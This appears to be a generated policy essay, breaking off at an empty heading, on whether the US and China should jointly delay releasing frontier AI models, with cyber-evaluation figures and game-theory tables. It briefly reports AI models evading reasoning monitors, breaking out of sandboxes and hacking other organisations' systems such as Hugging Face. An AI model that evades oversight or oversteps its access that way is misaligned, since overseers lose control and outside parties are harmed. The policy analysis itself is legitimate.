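# Should the United States and China jointly hold back the release of frontier generative AI?

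## What it means to hold back a model, and who decides

A frontier model is a general-purpose generative AI model with capabilities at or near the highest yet reached. These models answer requests in ordinary language and write prose and code, and the newest can work through long technical tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies in the United States and China make the leading ones. A company releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. The question is whether the two countries, and the companies competing within and between them, should agree to delay or limit the release of their most capable models.

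The question is about release because a general release lets every customer decide how to use a model's abilities, such as breaking into phones, when previously only the company that built it could. A rule about release would also cover something outsiders can see, since a release has a date, a price and published terms, whereas a training run happens in private. Many of the proposals made in 2026 are instead about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models. A company could do either without the other. It could keep each new model from the public for six months while building the next at full speed, or it could build slowly and publish every result on the day it finishes.

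### From internal use to open weights

A finished model can reach users in five ways, listed here from the most closed to the most open.

| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff, and the automated agents they run | Watch every task, stop any task, shut the model down | Damage an agent does outside the company; research the model has already sped up |
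| Selected partners | Organisations that the company has chosen or vetted | Log use, end a partner's access | Whatever the partners have learned |
| Filtered public access | Any customer, with some kinds of request blocked | Log requests, tighten the filters, close accounts, withdraw the model | Answers already given |
| Unrestricted hosted access | Any customer, with no special block on dangerous subjects | Log requests, add filters, close accounts, withdraw the model | Answers already given, on dangerous subjects too |
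| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run it | Publish a newer version, ask websites to remove the file | The release itself |

An agreement that covered only release would not address internal deployment, which carries real risk even though no customer sees it. OpenAI took precautions before it widened its staff's use of GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship it launched in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system, Control Room, that monitors the models' tasks and can halt them. Such monitoring has limits. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports from OpenAI's safety document that in some tests the new model evaded monitoring of its written reasoning better than its predecessor did. Bloomberg's *OpenAI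 Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also mentions a series of incidents in which test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other companies' platforms.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first users as a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, reached through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for helping organisations secure their software. The choice of partners is partly foreign policy. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Glasswing grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access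 to the earlier Claude Mythos. Access also tends to widen over time. Organisations can apply to use the current version, Mythos 5.2, through verification programmes for security work and life sciences, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it through a code-scanning product without joining the security programme.

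Everyone else gets Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable can go to all users because of its safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request, such as one for code that exploits a known flaw, a weaker model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that the company also keeps customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. The monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, which matters because an attacker can split a forbidden task into pieces that look innocent.

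Filters block some harmless requests, so companies keep loosening them. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the version before it, and the claim that it is just as safe comes from Anthropic itself. Users also find ways around filters. In OpenAI's first tests, GPT-6.2 resisted such attempts less well than GPT-6 Astra, and the company then adjusted what the model refuses.

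Distillation, a slower leak, is the training of one model on a stronger one's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic says that this happens at industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. It also says that its newest defences cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, which would still leave them with 1% to 10% of what they had been getting. Even if a company switches off a hosted model, it can't take back the outputs that someone has already used to train another.

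Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now offers its most capable model to the public without special filters. Anthropic's own benchmark of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published helps explain why. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, a less capable model, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards turned off. If these results are representative (the test used known flaws, which are presumably easier to find than new ones), unrestricted access even to the second-best model would give customers most of the ability that the company reserves for vetted defenders.

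With either kind of hosted access, the developer can still shut the model off. Anthropic did this in June, when it took Fable 5 offline after the US government restricted foreign access, and it later restored the model. A developer cannot shut off a model once its weights are open. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has the file has the model. A website can delete its own copy of the file, but not the copies other people hold. MacCarthy and Schonander, who use the looser term "open source", cite a US government report of July 2024, which says that people can download such a model, alter it and run it without the developer's knowledge or control, so the developer's safeguards are hard to keep in place.

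### Delaying, restricting, declining and pacing

A developer can hold back a model by delaying its release, restricting its use or declining to release it, and 2026 offers an example of each. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April but waited nine weeks to put a filtered model of the same class on general sale. At the time of the announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI restricted GPT-6.2 by tightening the default limits on security requests, which it concedes made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. OpenAI also declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying in late September that the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorised.

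Pacing happens before release, while a model is being developed. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems in the autumn and resumed after cutting the models off from the internet. The motive was containment, but any pause in training slows development. When training Fable 5.2, Anthropic limited the model's gains in skills that could speed up AI research, such as optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips, and kept it roughly at the level of Opus 5.5 in those areas. Anthropic didn't stop a training run, but it still restrained what it built, which no rule about release would have required.

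In practice, it can be hard to separate withholding a model from delaying it or releasing it to only some customers. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, so a customer who simply wanted a better Astra would have experienced a short delay. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a September launch to customers in one programme, with broad availability to follow, which made the same decision a release for some customers and a delay for the rest. Any agreement would have to specify which of these acts comply with it.

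It would also have to account for how often companies release models. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together launched 12 large proprietary models in the six weeks from 7 October to 18 November, and 44 over the year to that point, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). Many of these are light versions for everyday work, so the count overstates the pace at the frontier. Still, a company that waits nine weeks will probably see its rivals launch several models in that time.

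### The companies and the two governments

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and they mostly sell hosted access. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's flagships are Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as its frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. The public can use both through ChatGPT, and developers can build them into their software. Google added three models to its Gemini 4 line in November, of which Carbon is the heaviest. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup compiled from the vendors' pages, lists all these models as closed, meaning that customers can send them requests but cannot download them. Even without China, the companies are under heavy pressure from one another. OpenAI released GPT-6.2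 Astra days before Anthropic's planned stock-market debut, while raising money itself at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Chinese developers, by contrast, have mostly released their models openly. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing in July, call China's models "almost all open source" and say the aim is to embed them widely in technology at home and abroad. DeepSeek is the best-known case, and El Badil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) lists its V4.1-Flash among the leading models of November, in the open-weight class. The strategy has worked well enough that many American companies now depend on these models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models.

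Chinese developers may be starting to keep their most capable models closed. Alibaba, which publishes the widely used Qwen family, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November as a closed, hosted model. MacCarthy describes China as moving towards a requirement that its most capable models be closed and available only to approved users. One company's commercial decision is thin evidence for a state policy, and his article is an opinion piece, but a move towards closed models would matter a good deal for any agreement. A developer that sells hosted access can release a model in stages, watch what happens and pull it back, none of which is possible once weights are published. If one country's developers sell hosted access and the other's publish weights, a rule that only required a three-month wait before general release would have quite different effects in the two countries, because a mistaken release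 after the wait could be corrected only if the model was hosted.

In both countries, the company normally decides first whether to release a model, and the government can then step in. The United States can use export controls, and China can review AI systems before deployment. An agreement between the two governments would bind companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba only if each government turned it into a domestic rule. The companies would then have to obey that rule even when a rival's launch put them under the most pressure to release their own models.

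### Restraint alone, in parallel or by bargain

Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each finish a model that can break into most hospital networks. Restraint is unilateral if the American company delays release for three months so hospitals can repair their systems, and would do so whatever the Chinese company did. It is parallel if both companies wait because their own country's hospitals are exposed, and neither asks the other for anything. It is reciprocal if each waits on condition that the other does, so that a release by one frees the other to follow.

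Parallel restraint has a precedent between these two governments. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each side already held this policy for its own reasons, so the negotiators had to settle only the timing and setting of the announcement. They want the new US–China talks on AI to work the same way, with the two sides exchanging methods for testing models and reducing risks, and they would rule out any step that one side takes only because the other does. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, goes further and wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's development of AI and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". His proposal is reciprocal, and its wording concerns development and capability more than release.

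The two differ mainly in what each side has to know about the other. Parallel restraint needs no verification (checking that the other side keeps an agreement), because neither side relies on the other. For the same reason, it lasts only as long as each side has its own reasons to hold back. The nuclear statement required each leader to do only what he was already inclined to do, but it is doubtful that a company with a finished product worth billions would be inclined to hold it back.

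### What the case for coordination has to show

The case for a joint delay depends on three claims all being true. The first is that delay prevents harm. If nobody uses the weeks before a release to repair software or test the model, or if the same ability is about to appear elsewhere, holding back only postpones both the harm and the benefits.

The second claim is that neither side will delay enough alone, because fear of losing customers or ground to its rival leads each to release sooner than it would if it knew the other was waiting too. Without this claim, someone could accept the first and still see no need for an agreement, since each side may have reason enough to wait by itself. Anthropic waited nine weeks with no promise from anybody in China.

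The third claim is that the two sides could keep an agreement. A public launch is easy to spot, but a company quietly serving a few favoured customers, or its own government, is much harder to detect. A single release of open weights could not be undone, and it would happen before the other side had time to object.

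## What a delay in release can prevent, and what it cannot

Hospitals in Ohio and Sichuan run many of the same programs, so a flaw in one of them endangers hospitals in both places. If a company in either country releases a model that is good at finding such flaws, an attacker in a third country can use it against any of these hospitals. To do harm, the attacker has to get the model, learn to use it, and break into a hospital's systems before its staff have repaired the flaw. A delay in release helps mainly by giving the staff more time to repair it.

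A vulnerability is a flaw in software that attackers can use, an exploit is the code that takes advantage of it, and a patch is the repair. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Releasing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, which increases the risk to anyone who hasn't installed it. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports a finding by Google and its security arm Mandiant that attackers now use AI agents for whole stages of live intrusions. At least one operation turns a newly released patch into a working attack with no human involved. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw in some installations of OpenSSH, a standard program for logging in to servers, by the week after the site first covered it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies three days to patch.

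The damage from an attack also spreads to other countries. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, relay a warning from S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang that a cyberattack which shut down large parts of Chinese manufacturing would affect the world much as the COVID pandemic did. Even an American government that cared only about Americans would therefore have a reason to want the software in Chinese factories patched. A disease outbreak crosses borders by infection, whether or not the countries use the same software.

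### Tests of cyberattack and biological misuse

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other kind of test uses a cyber range, which simulates a whole attack. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from a first survey of a corporate network to full control of it. The attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

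The range was an easy target. AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone has given it access.

A newer version of Mythos Preview did better a few weeks later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. Anthropic had improved the model without renaming it, so a rule requiring only one test per model would have missed the change. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both came out above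 that trend. It is hard to say how far above, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

Anthropic's tests suggest that an attacker may no longer need years of training. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for a way to run code on somebody else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. In another test, the older Opus 4.6 produced two exploits for known Firefox flaws in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and they may not hold elsewhere.

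The public evidence on biology is thinner. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely as those using only the internet to write a feasible protocol for viral recovery, which means recreating a virus from scratch. AISI checked feasibility in a laboratory. The result still concerns only a written plan, and a person would have to obtain the materials and do the work. A fivefold rise from a very low starting point could also leave the absolute chance small.

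A fixed delay probably does less against bioweapons than against cyberattacks. Software makers can work through a list of flaws in 90 days, but a new vaccine usually takes longer. A restriction on release that keeps dangerous answers blocked for as long as the danger lasts would help more, though it would be only as effective as the laxest developer's version. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, refused requests about bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

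### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Carlini and colleagues report that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning, without specific training, so any company that makes its models better at code should expect something similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many rivals would match the model within 6 to 12 months.

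On the day of the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws that Anthropic had found were still unpatched. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine flaws into a complete attack. Anthropic also did not yet have filters strong enough for a public release.

Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The company offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June it announced about 150 more members, many of them in power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to about 200. MacCarthy and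 Schonander's figure of 150 appears to count only the members added in June. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access.

None of these members was Chinese. According to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays the New York Times, the refused request for access was made at a closed meeting in Singapore. US officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the White House National Security Council was alarmed.

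China got part of the benefit anyway. China Books Review's *Before parity* points out that Chinese users gain when the makers of global software patch it. A bank in Shanghai that runs Linux gets the same repairs as a bank in New York. But nobody in Glasswing had a reason to scan the software that Chinese firms wrote to replace Western products. The essay suggests that, in exchange for Chinese restraint, Washington could offer to have Anthropic's own engineers test the code of an agreed list of Chinese firms, with a cap on use. China may need some such arrangement to join in a delay, because a waiting period is worth much less to a country whose defenders can't use the model during it.

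### What defenders fixed

Companies that could repair their own products moved quickly. In its first update, published on 22 May and also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Oracle switched from quarterly to monthly security updates. Hackaday reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in the year by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday credits AI tools in general for the increase, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from Mythos Preview.

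By contrast, most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, remain unpatched. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities on 2 November, of which maintainers had patched 629, or 12%. The count includes any patch a maintainer has issued, even if users have not installed it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is human labour, because somebody has to confirm each flaw, write it up and design a repair. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

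Outside critics doubt even these figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, repeated the exercise in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he could find only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number on the dashboard, along with 1,654 duplicates. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, had received 45 reports. Of the 34 that he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed flaws of low severity. Garrity still thinks AI is valuable for finding flaws, but he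 complains that the project hasn't delivered what Anthropic promised at its launch, and the figures for open-source software support that complaint.

The number of patches is a crude measure of protection, because we can't work out from it how many attacks the delay prevented. Hackaday notes that of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026, only about 200 are on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have used. Most of the flaws that Glasswing members patched would probably never have hurt anyone, though a few could have been disastrous.

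### How a rival's release cuts the wait short

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 hospitals run a vulnerable system, and that every 30 days half of those still exposed install the patch. The share still exposed after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/30). If the company with the dangerous model waits 90 days to release it, 12.5% of the hospitals, or 125, are still exposed at release. If a rival releases an equal model on day 45, about 35% of the hospitals, or 354, are still exposed that day, and attackers can use the rival's model against them. Extending the first company's delay to 180 days would not protect any more hospitals from the rival's model.

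Damage continues after release because attackers keep attacking while hospitals are still patching. At this rate of repair, a hospital exposed on the day of release stays exposed for another 43 days on average (30 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). A release on day 45 is therefore followed by about 15,300 hospital-days of exposure, and a release on day 90 by about 5,400. By either measure, the amount of protection depends on the shorter of the two companies' waits. This is the core of the argument for coordinating, because the more patient company can't add any protection by waiting longer on its own.

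How much a longer joint wait would buy depends on how fast people patch.

| Time in which half the exposed systems get patched | Still exposed on day 45 | Still exposed on day 90 | Gain from waiting until day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1% | Under 0.1% | 1 percentage point |
| 30 days | 35% | 12.5% | 23 points |
| 240 days | 88% | 77% | 11 points |

A rival's early release does little harm if everyone patches within a week or two, and neither wait does much good if hardly anyone patches. The gain is largest, at 25 points, when half the systems still exposed get patched every 45 days.

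Anthropic's dashboard suggests that open-source software is near the bottom row. Many of the reports are recent, but if their average age were 45 days, the 12% patched so far would imply a half-life of around 240 days. Anthropic also says that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, presumably counting only patched bugs. By industry convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the software's maker 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic's nine-week wait was shorter than 90 days. So a joint delay would help open-source users far more if it came with money for maintainers.

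Something close to the hospital example happened in the spring. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. The two models also scored about the same on a set of expert tasks, 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. With the invented 30-day half-life, 59% of the hospitals would still have been exposed on day 23. That figure would overstate the danger if OpenAI's filters kept the model's full ability from ordinary customers, since AISI's scores measure what a model can do under test.

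The rival in that case was American. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open-weight models, the kind that Chinese developers have mostly released, 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. So for a 90-day wait in 2026, an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI mattered most. China's participation matters more if the wait is longer or the gap narrows. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, the newest Chinese open model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it scored well below the latest frontier models. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits. Once a model of that kind reaches the level of Mythos Preview, anyone who downloads it will be able to use those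 capabilities with little to stop them.

*Before parity* proposes a rule that follows this logic. A "defensive catch-up period" would begin when a model crosses a defined capability threshold above the current state of the art, and the United States would ask Beijing to promise the same restraint if a Chinese model took the lead. The hospital example suggests that the rule needs amending to bind the second company to cross the threshold as well as the first. Otherwise, the second company could end the period at any time by releasing its own model.

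Even if everyone obeyed a rule delaying release, it would protect less over time, because other people find the same flaws. Hackaday reports that the OpenSSH team has seen several cases in which a researcher independently discovered a bug that an AI tool had already identified. The team now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

### Accidents and uses that a release rule would miss

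In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No rule about release would have covered that attack, because it came from OpenAI's internal systems. Both companies paused some training after the incidents, which Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) treats as a reason for the two governments to discuss pacing. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who calls the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like.

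Delaying a release can reduce risk or add to it. Extra weeks of testing may show that a model is unfit for release, as OpenAI decided about GPT-6.1 Astra. But during those weeks a powerful model is running inside the company, where few outsiders can examine it, and a company barred from selling a model has a strong incentive to use it for its own research instead. A release rule that did not cover internal deployment could therefore shift some of the risk from public use to use inside the company.

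A delay in release also does not prevent theft. The China Books Review essay assumes that Chinese intelligence is trying hard to get at Mythos, and says that China's incentive for sabotage grows as it sees itself as further behind. A stolen model would reach the kind of user the delay was meant to exclude. Governments can also use a withheld model openly. Anthropic said in April that it was discussing Mythos's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials, and a promise to keep a product off the market would not stop a state from using it to attack.

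### What waiting costs

Most of the defenders a delay is supposed to help do not have access to the model during it. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, but the Glasswing programme had only about 200 members in June. One member, a bank, used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Banks outside the programme could not use the model. Governments can also exclude defenders. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a US export order in June cut off access for everyone abroad, including cyber defenders in partner countries.

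A delay denies the public the model's other uses, and for a general-purpose model that loss may be large. Nobody can reliably estimate it, but the hospital example shows how the benefit of waiting shrinks over time. The first 30 days protect 500 hospitals, the next 30 protect 250 and the next 30 protect 125, while the public gives up about the same amount each month. At some point another month isn't worth it, which favours a fixed and fairly short waiting period. A filtered release reduces the loss further, since a chemist or a novelist can use the model while the security functions stay blocked.

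Selective access also gives power to whoever grants it and to those who receive it. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members, and the launch partners included several of the world's largest technology companies and one of its largest banks. These partners could repair their own products months before smaller competitors could, and Anthropic held details of thousands of unpatched flaws in other people's software. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with members from the public and private sectors might be better suited to run such work in the long term.

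Outsiders also learn less. Carlini and colleagues concede that withholding the details makes some of their claims hard to verify. To partly remedy this, they published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a document, so that anyone can later check that Anthropic already had a given finding. A hash doesn't show whether the flaw is serious or whether the total is right. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in June that the company was simply telling people to "trust us". He found something suspicious in the data but couldn't check it without the missing details. AISI's tests answer part of this objection by independently confirming that the model can attack weak networks, but they don't establish how many flaws it found or how dangerous those are.

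### The argument for gradual public release

Some people would rather release each new ability as it is developed. They argue that users, schools, banks and software makers adapt to what they have experienced, and learn more from a series of small shocks than from one large one. Long delays would make each step bigger. The history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks, offers some support. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues write that they did, but that fuzzers are now a critical part of how defenders secure open-source code.

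Glasswing also provides evidence that a weaker model can do a lot for defence when it is widely available. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a code-scanning product, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By about the same date, the withheld model's reports to open-source maintainers had led to 75 patches for serious flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to customers fixing their own code, and the two counts don't cover the same kinds of flaw.

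Carlini and colleagues, who make the fuzzer comparison, still chose to delay the release of Mythos Preview. They expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run but think attackers may have it at first, and the delay was meant to cover that early period. The comparison is also imperfect. A fuzzer only finds a crash, and a skilled person must then work out how to exploit it, whereas Mythos Preview could do both for someone with no training.

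People also probably do not need access to a model to adapt to it. Anthropic says that Glasswing prompted many organisations outside the programme to scan their own code with models already on sale. They had learned from an announcement, backed by test results, that attacks were about to become cheaper. This supports publishing a model's capabilities well before its release, which a delay makes possible.

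Learning from small shocks works only if the shocks stay small. A company can often keep them small with a hosted model. In biology, the first serious mistake might be an outbreak, which later adaptation could not undo. Publishing open weights on the first day isn't gradual, since everyone gets the whole model at once. Most of the argument is compatible with waiting a few months and then giving filtered access to a widening group of users, roughly as Anthropic did.

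## Why rivals release early even when both would prefer to wait

Waiting longer than a rival adds no protection, so each company has to guess what the other will do before deciding when to release. Two governments are in the same position. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, distinguishes two situations that can look identical from outside. In the first, each side releases early because that is better for it whatever the other does. In the second, both sides are willing to wait and release early only because each expects the other to. The two situations have different remedies, so it matters which one the United States and China are in.

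### A game between two countries

Suppose each country has a finished model that is good at finding software flaws. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to release it now or wait three months. The invented payoffs below represent how well each country does overall, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| | China waits | China releases |
|---|---|---|
| US waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
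| US releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China waits, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If China releases, the United States gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Releasing is better in both cases, which makes it the dominant strategy. China has the same payoffs, so both countries release and get 2, although each would get 3 if both waited.

In this prisoner's dilemma, the United States would release even if it were certain that China would wait, because its payoff would be 4 from releasing and 3 from waiting. A promise to wait would not change that decision unless something else changed the payoffs, such as a penalty or a long series of later rounds in which each side can detect and punish a breach.

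The table leaves out the harm that a release does to both countries. Suppose the first release lowers each country's payoff by 1.5, through attacks on its hospitals and firms, and a second release lowers it by another 0.5. The second does less harm because attackers already gained the ability from the first. A country that releases alone then gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and the one that waited gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If both release, each gets 2 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.

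| | China waits | China releases |
|---|---|---|
| US waits | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| US releases | 2.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

The United States now does better to wait if China waits (3 against 2.5), but it still does better to release if China releases (0 against −0.5). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The game has two equilibria, one where both countries wait and one where both release. In each, neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

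Which outcome occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If American officials think China will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) to the United States on average, and releasing is worth 2.5*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half. An American official who thought joint waiting was the best outcome for both countries, but put the chance of Chinese restraint at 40%, would expect 0.9 from waiting and 1.0 from releasing, and should release. Chinese officials who foresaw this would release too, confirming each side's expectations about the other.

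The problem has become one of assurance. Each country will wait without the threat of a penalty if it has good reason to think the other will wait too. Promises help more here than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a country that believes its rival's promise does better by waiting. But a promise is still weak evidence, because a country that secretly planned to release would make the same one. It would get 2.5 if its rival waited and nothing if its rival released, so it would want its rival to wait.

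These payoffs are for countries. A company's payoffs differ because most of the harm from its release falls on others, such as hospitals and banks it doesn't own. If a company bears only a third of the 1.5 in harm, it gets 3.5 by releasing alone, more than the 3 it gets if both wait, which puts it back in a prisoner's dilemma. So two governments could be in a stag hunt while their companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would then have to trust the other and also make its own companies wait. The number of companies makes this harder. If a company has seven rivals, and each is 90% likely to wait regardless of the others, the chance that all seven wait is only 48%.

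### What the formal models find

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, presents a model close to these tables. Two countries race to build AI that can replace human thinking at most tasks, and each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

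Accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff, before the shared cost *c*, by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in what the paper calls a coordination game, with the structure of a stag hunt. With invented values of *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2, so any shared cost above 2 makes mutual caution stable.

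The RAND model, like most of this literature, is about pacing, but its comparison of prize and shared cost also applies to release. The model leaves out the possibility, noted by Abraham and colleagues, that a country might gain by coming second and benefiting from the leader's work. This probably matters more for release, because a company that puts its model on sale gives its rivals something to distil, which shrinks the prize for going first.

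#### Closeness and information

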